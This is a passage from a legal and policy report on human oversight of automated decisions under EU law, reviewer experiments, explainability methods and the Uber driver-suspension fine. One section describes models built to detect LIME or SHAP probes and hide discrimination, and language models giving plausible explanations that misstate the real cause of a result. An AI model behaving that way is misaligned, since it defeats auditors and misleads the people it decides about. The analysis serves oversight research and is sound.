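Such a model might even be illegal, because the Act prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The Commission distinguishes this from police tools that also rely on past criminal behaviour and other verifiable facts. A model that scores Maria from her booking, without any fact linking her to an offence, comes close to the prohibition. A government would have to argue that the model identifies possible involvement in crime instead of predicting it, or that the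 reviewer's later enquiries mean the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling.

Among the earlier Dutch systems, the childcare benefits model would probably be high-risk under the welfare category. SyRI is harder to classify, partly because the Commission excludes purely administrative proceedings from the police category and partly because the State described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree.

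### Is a written rule an AI system?

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If an investigator wrote the rule that flags late cash bookings on a certain route, the software that applies it to Maria is probably not an AI system. Software that simply compares passport numbers isn't one either. The trained model that produces her score clearly is.

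A written rule based on a pattern that a machine found is a difficult case. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes a program that uses past data to identify the routes and seasons with the most overstays. A separate rules engine, which the Commission expressly says is not an AI system, then flags named travellers who fit those indicators. Neither part is high-risk on its own, but the Commission treats the combination as one high-risk system.

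This would affect a passenger information unit that used a program to find a pattern, such as smugglers booking aisle seats on Tuesdays, and then turned the pattern into a search rule. The unit might argue that the machine's part ended when an official studied the pattern and wrote the rule herself, but another of the Commission's examples weakens that argument. In that example, a system that only analyses past document fraud is outside the border category, but it comes within the category if someone later uses the patterns to sort named individuals. Both examples concern borders, not police work, although the Commission applies its principle about combined systems to every area on the list.

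The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply to rules written entirely by people. Such rules are the easiest kind to understand, but a reviewer who sees only the word "hit" can't read the rule behind it and has to rely on the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling for any claim to see it.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing the system

Article 22 GDPR mainly concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a human can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the wording of Article 22. They compare required approval to a gate, which someone may open without looking, and oversight to a switch, which an overseer need not use in most cases but must be prepared and able to use.

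Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans a month. The bank could have a clerk approve each refusal in ten seconds, or it could let the refusals take effect automatically and have an analyst study 50 of them closely, with the power to suspend the software. If the software wrongly counts neighbours' debts against applicants, the analyst might notice the pattern, while the clerk would see a series of plausible refusals. However, the analyst may do nothing for the other 950 people that month. Each of them could ask for a human to reconsider her case under Article 22, but not under Article 14.

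Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR also differ less in practice than in wording, because regulators and the Amsterdam court have refused to accept token human participation under Article 22. The better argument for Article 14 is that it gives companies less reason to add a human for appearances, since a company can escape Article 22 by adding a reviewer who is just good enough but can't escape Article 14 that way.

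The same person often has to do both jobs. Maria's reviewer is a gate, since no hit may reach the police without her, and she is also the obvious person to notice when the software has gone wrong. Baum and Laux warn that someone who keeps a process running may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having other people look at overall patterns, and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark. For instance, a unit could occasionally mix in old cases whose outcomes it already knows. Article 14 doesn't separate the roles as neatly as Baum and Laux do, because its two-person rule for biometric identification clearly creates a gate.

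### Interpreting a result without knowing the reason

A duty to let people interpret an output doesn't require giving them a reason for each result. Someone can correctly interpret a 70% chance of rain without knowing anything about air pressure. Maria's reviewer can likewise interpret 0.87 correctly if she knows that it is a ranking and that most passengers with similar scores are innocent, even though she doesn't know why Maria scored 0.87. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available" and doesn't expressly require the provider to make any.

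Other parts of paragraph 4 support a stronger duty. To disregard the output "in any particular situation", an overseer needs a reason to distrust that result. A loan officer may find one in the applicant's payslips. Maria's reviewer has little evidence besides the booking, so she may be unable to use her power to override the score in practice unless the system also shows her what produced it. Oversight is also supposed to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and an overseer cannot detect a discriminatory factor from the score alone.

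The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allows for this difference. On that reading, a provider must supply individual reasons where the overseer has hardly anything else to examine, but not where she can judge the case from other evidence. This would fit the rest of EU law well, but it draws a specific duty from very general words, and a provider could reasonably reply that the legislators would have mentioned reasons if they had wanted to require them.

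The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the EDPS thinks operators need all the information necessary to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, and that the decisions should be explainable. This is much closer to what Maria's reviewer needs, but the advice doesn't bind the companies that build the software.

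Even a clear duty might not produce reliable reasons. The ethicist Peter Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that engineers' explanations of complex models are approximations, which become less reliable as the models' complexity increases. People may trust these explanations and still fail to notice an unfair decision. He concludes that the law should allow full automation only with models simple enough to interpret directly, and that nobody should automate decisions based on predictions of how people will behave.

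The warning is sound, but the conclusion may be too strict for human review. Even an approximate explanation can give an employee something to check, such as Jonas's credit enquiries. Simple models avoid the problem of unreliable explanations, which is a good reason to prefer them where they predict almost as well as complex ones.

### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

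This right doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, unlike the one the Court of Justice confirmed in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, so it would have helped Uber's drivers even if the human review had been genuine. The organisation that made the decision must also give the explanation itself, so a bank would have to explain its own refusal.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the Article 86 right may have little practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 does apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right. But this criticism is least convincing when a human reviewer has genuinely taken part in the decision, because the GDPR right then usually no longer applies, while Article 86 still does.

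A bigger weakness is how little the explanation has to contain. A bank might write: "Our software rated your application as high-risk. An employee considered this rating together with your income and debts, and we refused the loan because the overall risk was too high." The letter describes the software's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't explain the rating. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The letter fails that standard because the customer can't tell which fact to dispute.

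A bank that runs credit-scoring software itself is clearly the deployer, but one that only buys a score from an agency could argue that the agency alone uses the AI system and that Article 86 doesn't apply to the bank. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score as a decision, and it could perhaps do the same here. Air passengers face a different problem because EU and national laws can restrict the Article 86 right, and governments will want such restrictions for police work.

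### Drivers, couriers and the Platform Work Directive

Drivers and couriers have stronger rights under Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. The rules cover any electronic system that makes or supports decisions that significantly affect these workers, whether or not the system counts as AI. They therefore also apply to fraud software made entirely of written rules.

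Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee their systems and override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline staff for this work, which is a sensible protection given that Polish job centre clerks said they feared their supervisors' reaction. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

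Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the platform must send a precise and well-supported answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

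The platform must also designate a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision. The contact person can't discuss reasons she doesn't know, so the platform has to make them available to a member of its own staff. If the software had flagged a driver for cancellation fraud, for example, the contact person would have to know that, and the driver could tell her why he had cancelled. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains such a clear rule.

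A careless platform could still have an employee copy the software's reason into a letter and sign it. But the worker would at least know what to dispute, and the employee would have to discuss the reason with them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so a driver in a state that misses the deadline has to use the GDPR and existing national law. National courts must interpret that national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

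### The delay and the official guidance

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. For the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment and law enforcement, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

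Some systems may have longer to comply. The 2024 text gave AI components already in use in the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030.

The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026, and the article is in the chapter on supervision and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems. A customer could therefore argue that she already has this right. A bank would reply that the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The bank's argument makes more practical sense, because nobody has to make the system's output interpretable until December 2027.

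In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and it planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The draft guidelines do not specify how much an overseer must understand.

The most practical official guidance so far is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It is for EU institutions, but DLA Piper also recommends it to companies. According to the firm, it covers training, decision logs, appeals and the authority to override or suspend a system, and it suggests measuring how many errors reviewers detect as well as how often they disagree with the software. Measuring both would give an organisation much better evidence than an override rate alone.

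In June 2026, the Commission and the EDPB were still preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the guidelines would cover transparency, among other subjects, and that a final version could follow by the end of the year.

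## 2019 to 2026: experiments on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

The legal case for showing reviewers a machine's reasons rests on the assumption that they will then notice when a result is wrong. Experiments since 2019 have given this assumption little support. Explanations often make people more willing to accept a result without making them better at telling right results from wrong ones. The evidence is less clear for experienced staff doing their own jobs, who are the people meant to carry out reviews under EU law.

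### Recruiters and bankers who could see the bias

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the most relevant experiments, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they hired had added well or the person they lent to had repaid a lot.

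One group of 460 professionals decided without recommendations. A second group of 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group of 477 received them from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both of these groups also saw how the model had weighed each characteristic. The third group could therefore see that an applicant got two pluses for being male or two minuses for being female. The researchers also warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

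The professionals followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. When they decided alone, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women when they used the biased one. The biased model also shifted their choices against Italians.

Participants didn't always follow either model, though. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good. Evidently, people can still absorb a system's bias when they distrust it.

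The experiment can't show whether explanations made decisions better or worse, because every recommendation came with one. It does show that displaying an improper factor isn't enough to stop it from influencing the decision. The incentives may explain part of this, since the game paid for performance and not for fairness. But the 13 participants who later gave interviews or joined workshops said that in their jobs too, they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

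### The European Data Protection Supervisor's doubts

The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight lists several assumptions that can mislead, including the belief that explainable AI improves oversight. Its main reason is that explanations clarify how a system handles routine cases but may not reveal when the system can't handle a case, which is when reviewers are needed most.

In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. When software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, they chose the right treatment significantly less often. In another study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience.

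The mammogram result complicates the argument that a reviewer with good independent evidence does not need an explanation of the machine's output. The radiologists could examine the scan themselves, but the wrong suggestion still affected what they saw in it. Independent evidence makes it possible to catch an error, but the reviewer also has to examine that evidence with an open mind.

The EDPS sees clear advantages in models that reviewers can read directly, such as written rules or decision trees, for credit scoring and similar tasks where people have no intuition about the right answer. It also cites work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggesting that people value explanations most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and they stand to gain from being right. Explanations may reduce automation bias in those conditions.

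### What researchers found between 2019 and 2024

The earlier experiments mostly used members of the public. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people risk scores to help them predict the behaviour of criminal defendants. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, these people predicted better than those without scores but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so their departures from the algorithm made predictions worse on average. The scores reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but had unequal effects by race among high-risk defendants.

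Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong, and became no more accurate. Explanations were supposed to help people better judge when to disagree. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on predicting incomes, in which explanations beyond a simple confidence figure had no significant effect on trust and could make the joint decisions less accurate.

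Zana Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people weren't really thinking about the explanations. In 2021, they tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to make people think, such as requiring a first decision before showing the machine's advice. These reduced overreliance on the advice. A person who already has an answer and a reason for it may see little point in making the effort to start again.

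In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants followed advice selectively. They overrode advice that other evidence contradicted, but followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. If people judge advice partly by whether it confirms what they already believe, they could find an explanation that fits a prejudice more persuasive than an accurate one.

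In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of over a hundred studies. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humanwashing*, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Performance fell in decision tasks but improved in creative ones. It also fell when the AI alone was better than the human alone, and improved when it wasn't.

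This is a demanding comparison, because a human-machine team can outperform the unaided human and still do worse than the machine alone. The last finding is probably the most useful for the law. A reviewer is most likely to improve on a system when she has information it lacks, such as who paid for a ticket or why a customer moved house.

### A hundred refused loans

Suppose a bank's software refuses 100 loans. Eighty of the applicants would have defaulted, and the other 20 would have repaid. A reviewer checks all 100 refusals without the software's reasons in the first version of the experiment, and with them in the second.

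| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals she confirms (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong refusals she overturns (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Times she agrees with the software | 72 | 88 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 76 |
| Good customers who still get no loan | 8 | 16 |

The reasons sound sensible, so the reviewer agrees with the refusals more often. She makes eight fewer mistakes on the correct refusals but eight more on the wrong ones, which doubles the number of good customers refused a loan. Her overall accuracy stays at 76%, below the 80% she would have reached by accepting every refusal.

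In general, explanations raise accuracy only if:

(share of correct results × rise in their acceptance) > (share of wrong results × rise in their acceptance)

In the example, both sides equal 8% (0.8 × 10% and 0.2 × 40%). With very accurate software, the left side is larger than the right. A bank could then report that explanations had improved its decisions even though its reviewers, whose job is to find errors, had almost stopped finding them.

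In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) observed a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a certain theme linked some of them, a task meant to resemble a forensic analyst's search for a match. Some had no help, while others received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence with the system's help but received no recommendation.

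Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. To see what had changed, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish a real match from a false one and how much evidence they demand before saying "match". They calculated the second quantity, the criterion *c*, as:

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real matches that a person accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of false matches they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means that a person accepts a match on less evidence. A bare recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19 relative to no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant change.

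A lower threshold hardly matters in a word puzzle, but it would lead Maria's reviewer to report more innocent passengers to the police, and nobody would notice from the accuracy figures. Participants who were better at the task shifted just as much, although they were lay people, not forensic analysts.

### Caseworkers, police officers and border guards

Newer experiments are closer to real public work. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. Those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot averaged 70%, and those who saw the most accurate versions averaged 76%.

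Wrong suggestions from the chatbot reduced accuracy most on the questions that caseworkers answered best unaided, where errors should have been easiest to spot. Accuracy on those questions fell by two thirds. The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. When every suggestion was correct, they answered 65% of the hardest questions correctly, up from 22%, but copying the chatbot would have given them 100%. They made both kinds of mistake because they often couldn't tell which suggestions were right. The experiment varied the chatbot's accuracy but not its explanations, so it shows how large a problem explanations would have to solve.

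*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch experiment in which 12 retired police officers and 180 lay people chose where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, made an initial choice, saw the AI system's choice and then made a final decision. Depending on the group, the system gave a text explanation, a graphic one, both or neither.

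None of the explanations helped the lay participants judge when to rely on the system (partial eta squared, the share of variation that the type of explanation accounts for, was below 0.01). The officers' results showed no major differences either, but with about three officers in each group, the study could have detected only a huge effect. Officers who saw both text and graphics trusted the system more (61 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 41 for the others) but made no better decisions. Twelve of the lay participants said they simply followed the system when its explanation was hard to understand. The researchers invented the "correct" location in each round, so the results are better evidence about trust in the system than about catching criminals.

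Daish and colleagues tried explaining a system's bias instead of its individual results. They asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or refuse parole unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how strongly the system favoured one ethnic group. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The researchers report that decisions became fairer, because the gap between each person's accuracy for black and white candidates shrank.

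However, participants each made only 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. Even an unbiased person will do better on one group than the other by luck, and this gap tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. The table compares the reported gaps with the gaps expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap | Gap from luck alone |
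|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Luck could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation. When participants refused parole, they were also right more often with the charts (63%) than unaided (45%), although with eight decisions each, many people's unaided figure must be based on only a few refusals. The idea deserves a better test, because reviewers of individual cases could hardly detect bias on their own.

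Staff also pay more attention to some results than others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but noticed extreme ones. In a field experiment at public employment agencies, Arni and Körtner (2026, *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*) gave caseworkers predictions of how long each client would remain unemployed. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the way the agencies had intended.

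An algorithm's confidence may be more useful than its explanations to border guards who have to detect passport photos that blend two people's faces. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026) reports that the human adds little when the algorithm is very confident but adds useful information when it is uncertain. A border authority could therefore send the uncertain cases to its guards. This works for faces because guards can examine the photos themselves, but it does not work for passengers' risk scores.

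*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender played a part. Offering reviewers explanations may therefore achieve little unless they are required to view them.

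### Explanations that don't describe the real cause

All of this assumes that the explanation is true. An unfaithful explanation sounds plausible but doesn't describe what produced the result. Engineers risk producing one whenever they use a second program to explain a complex model.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment used LIME, a popular method for generating explanations. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula become the explanation, which therefore describes the model only approximately.

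Another method, SHAP, calculates how much the score changes when one adds a fact about the person, and averages this over every order in which one could add the facts. Suppose a model gives Maria 0.31 before taking account of her late booking or her cash payment, 0.85 with either of them and 0.87 with both. Adding the cash first raises the score by 0.54, but adding it second raises it by only 0.02:

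contribution of cash = (0.54 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.28

The late booking also gets 0.28. When the reviewer learns that Maria's aunt paid in cash because she has no bank card, the reviewer subtracts 0.28 from 0.87. That leaves 0.59, well below the threshold of 0.80, so the reviewer concludes that the model wouldn't flag Maria without the cash payment. In fact, the model would still give Maria 0.85 for the late booking alone. SHAP's figures are correct by its own definition, but they don't show whether the model would still flag Maria without the cash payment, which is what the reviewer is most likely to ask.

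A company can also manipulate explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys research showing that both LIME and SHAP can be made to hide discrimination. These methods test a model on altered copies of a case. The copies often look unlike any real case, so a developer can build a model that recognises them and treats them fairly while it discriminates against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods which reconstruct a model's reasons after a decision can never certify that the model reasons fairly. They also cite evidence that explanations tend to be worse for members of minorities, who may need them most.

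Language models pose a different problem because they can explain their results in fluent prose. They generate an explanation like any other text, by producing words that are likely to follow what came before, and nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the calculation behind the original result. For example, a model might rate an applicant lower because of a foreign surname and then write that her income is irregular. The reviewer checks her payslips, finds that her income does vary and confirms the refusal.

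Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which narrative explanations discouraged people from correcting a model's mistakes, because people relied on how convincing the text sounded. The article is a secondhand account and the weakest evidence here, though it fits what Bansal and colleagues found with simpler explanations.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it points to something the reviewer can verify. If a language model writes that a lease on page 12 expired in March, the reviewer can check page 12, whether or not the lease influenced the model. This helps her decide whether the result is right, but not whether the person's surname affected the result. To test that, someone has to change the surname, keep everything else the same and run the case again, preferably many times. An auditor can do this, but a reviewer with a queue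 of files normally can't.

### Designs that keep reviewers thinking

The order in which reviewers see information appears to matter as much as the explanation itself. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before showing them the system's, at least when the decision isn't urgent. Benk and Miller's participants kept their standard of evidence when they could explore the data without a recommendation. However, they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. Taking two thirds longer may be a problem for an authority that bought its software to save time.

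In passenger screening, it is also difficult for reviewers to decide before they know the software's result, because they see a booking like Maria's only if the software flagged it. A unit could hide the result by mixing flagged bookings with unflagged ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and some evidence suggests that awareness helps. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such warnings reduce how much people adopt a system's bias. The Joint Research Centre also warned its participants, with disappointing results, so a warning alone is probably not enough. The EDPS recommends letting staff experience the system's failures during training, an approach that research has linked to lower automation bias.

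Airport security offers a way to keep reviewers alert. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image and immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed it. The EDPS includes planted errors in its 2026 checklist, along with regular tests of how staff decide without the system, a maximum workload per shift and confidence scores for each result. It also asks for plain-language summaries of either the system's logic or the reasons for each decision, so a general explanation of the system would be enough.

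### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green went further in 2022, arguing from this research that laws requiring human oversight rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). If they can't, he argued, the rules fail and also let authorities adopt flawed algorithms because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes, then avoid responsibility when the human doesn't.

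The Dutch childcare benefits model fits this description closely. The employees' manual checks made the process look careful while the model went on using nationality. An explanation could strengthen that appearance, because a signature under a list of sensible reasons looks better in court than a signature under a score, whether or not the employee thought about either.

The EDPS shares part of this worry. According to its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem and should not go into use until that problem is fixed. Passenger screening would have trouble meeting this standard, since reviewers discard most of the hits. The checklist addresses EU institutions and doesn't bind the national units.

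The best reply to Green is that customers use explanations too, and they have a strong motive to check them and often know facts that nobody at the bank does. Jonas could see that six credit enquiries concerned the same used car, which a reviewer might not have guessed from the list. The EDPS accordingly expects explanations to let people understand, review and challenge the decisions about them, though it doubts how much explanations help the overseer.

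Explanations also help auditors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw that the model penalised women, but the model still influenced them. The same screen would give a supervisory authority enough evidence to open an investigation, and the authority could stop the model's use for everyone. But explanations can be unfaithful to the model, so a list without discriminatory factors doesn't prove that the model is fair. Auditors therefore also need access to the model.

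This reply is a better justification for explanations than for human review. If reviewers rarely catch errors even when given good reasons, an authority can't cite their approval as evidence that a system is safe. The EDPS discusses a proposal by Johann Laux that addresses this more directly by requiring organisations to justify their use of a system and publish tests of how well their human oversight works. The authority would then have to prove Green's assumption.

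### How far the results apply to legal review

Much of the most discouraging evidence comes from participants with little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by working quickly, on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker automation bias or none.

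That is encouraging, but wrong advice also misled the clinicians, radiologists and Los Angeles caseworkers, who were all professionals. The caseworkers' results include the 37% who failed an attention check, because the researchers thought that including distracted people reflected the job realistically.

Real reviewers can also telephone the applicant or ask a colleague, which experiments rarely allow. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an estimate, from a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two thirds of their interventions. Such information is a reason to involve a human, but discretion also carries risks. *Man and machine* reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that in a separate study of sentencing,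 a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

Working conditions may affect oversight more than what reviewers see on screen. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, studied the profiling of unemployed people in Poland and found that policy, organisation and professional norms, as well as the technology, shaped clerks' oversight. An experiment that gives every participant the same quiet half-hour session can't reproduce workplace pressures such as a supervisor who dislikes overrides.

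Error rates also differ between experiments and real use. Benk and Miller's system was wrong in 30% of cases, which regularly reminded participants to be careful. A reviewer of a very accurate system might wait weeks for a mistake, and the EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. By contrast, nearly all hits from a search for unknown terrorists are false, so a slight increase in a reviewer's willingness to confirm them would harm far more innocent people than the same increase would with a system that is usually right, like Benk and Miller's.

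The largest gap is that experiments mostly measure whether people pick the correct answer, while a legal reviewer must also judge whether the result rests on lawful grounds and often has to give her own written reasons. Even if the software correctly flags a smuggler, the result is unlawful if it selected him because of his ethnicity. Hardly any of these experiments measured whether explanations help people notice unlawful grounds. The Joint Research Centre came closest, but its participants could see the improper factor and had no duty to reject it. A unit or a bank could test this on its own closed files by planting unlawful criteria in some of them, showing the explanations to a random half of its reviewers and requiring all of them to justify their decisions.

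## 2025 and 2026: the Uber fine and the proposed rewriting of Article 22

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that the company had suspended and removed drivers without any human involvement. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. At the time, the EU institutions were discussing a proposal to rewrite Article 22, the provision on which most of the case was based.

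### Suspended for a detour, removed for low ratings

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. (This is not the Belgian human rights organisation that challenged the passenger-data law.) The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL, the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

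The new fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the AP, permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed, so the AP considered the effects significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

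The AP found what CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. In the Amsterdam appeal decided in 2023, by contrast, Uber could point to a risk team, but the judges found its work largely symbolic.

### What Uber disputes

Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, which the Dutch regulator disputes. Uber accepts that software suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, but says that these suspensions were usually brief and that a human reviewed such accounts before it closed any permanently. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that Uber also told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined policies "discontinued years ago". The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

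The European regulators' 2018 guidelines give some support to the argument about brief suspensions, since they mention a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign that a decision is significant. An hour's suspension is different from a week's. But a driver who rents his car by the week may not be able to afford even a few days without income, and he can't know at the start how long the suspension will last.

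Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If the fine concerned only those drivers, it would come to about €6.5 million each (824,990,000 ÷ 126). However, the count of 126 drivers covers one year and one reason for deactivation, while the AP examined several years and also counted fraud suspensions, which may have been far more numerous. The number of people affected is a legitimate factor in setting GDPR fines, so the courts will probably want a fuller count.

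Uber's size explains much of the fine. The AP could fine Uber up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and imposed a little under half of that, as calculated by PPC Land (2026).

Uber's current system of human reviews and appeals doesn't answer the main charge either, unless a person was involved before Uber closed the accounts. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) points out that an appeal can remedy an automated decision but doesn't change how the company made it. If software closes a driver's account on Friday and an employee restores it on Monday, the driver has still lost a weekend's work because of a fully automated decision.

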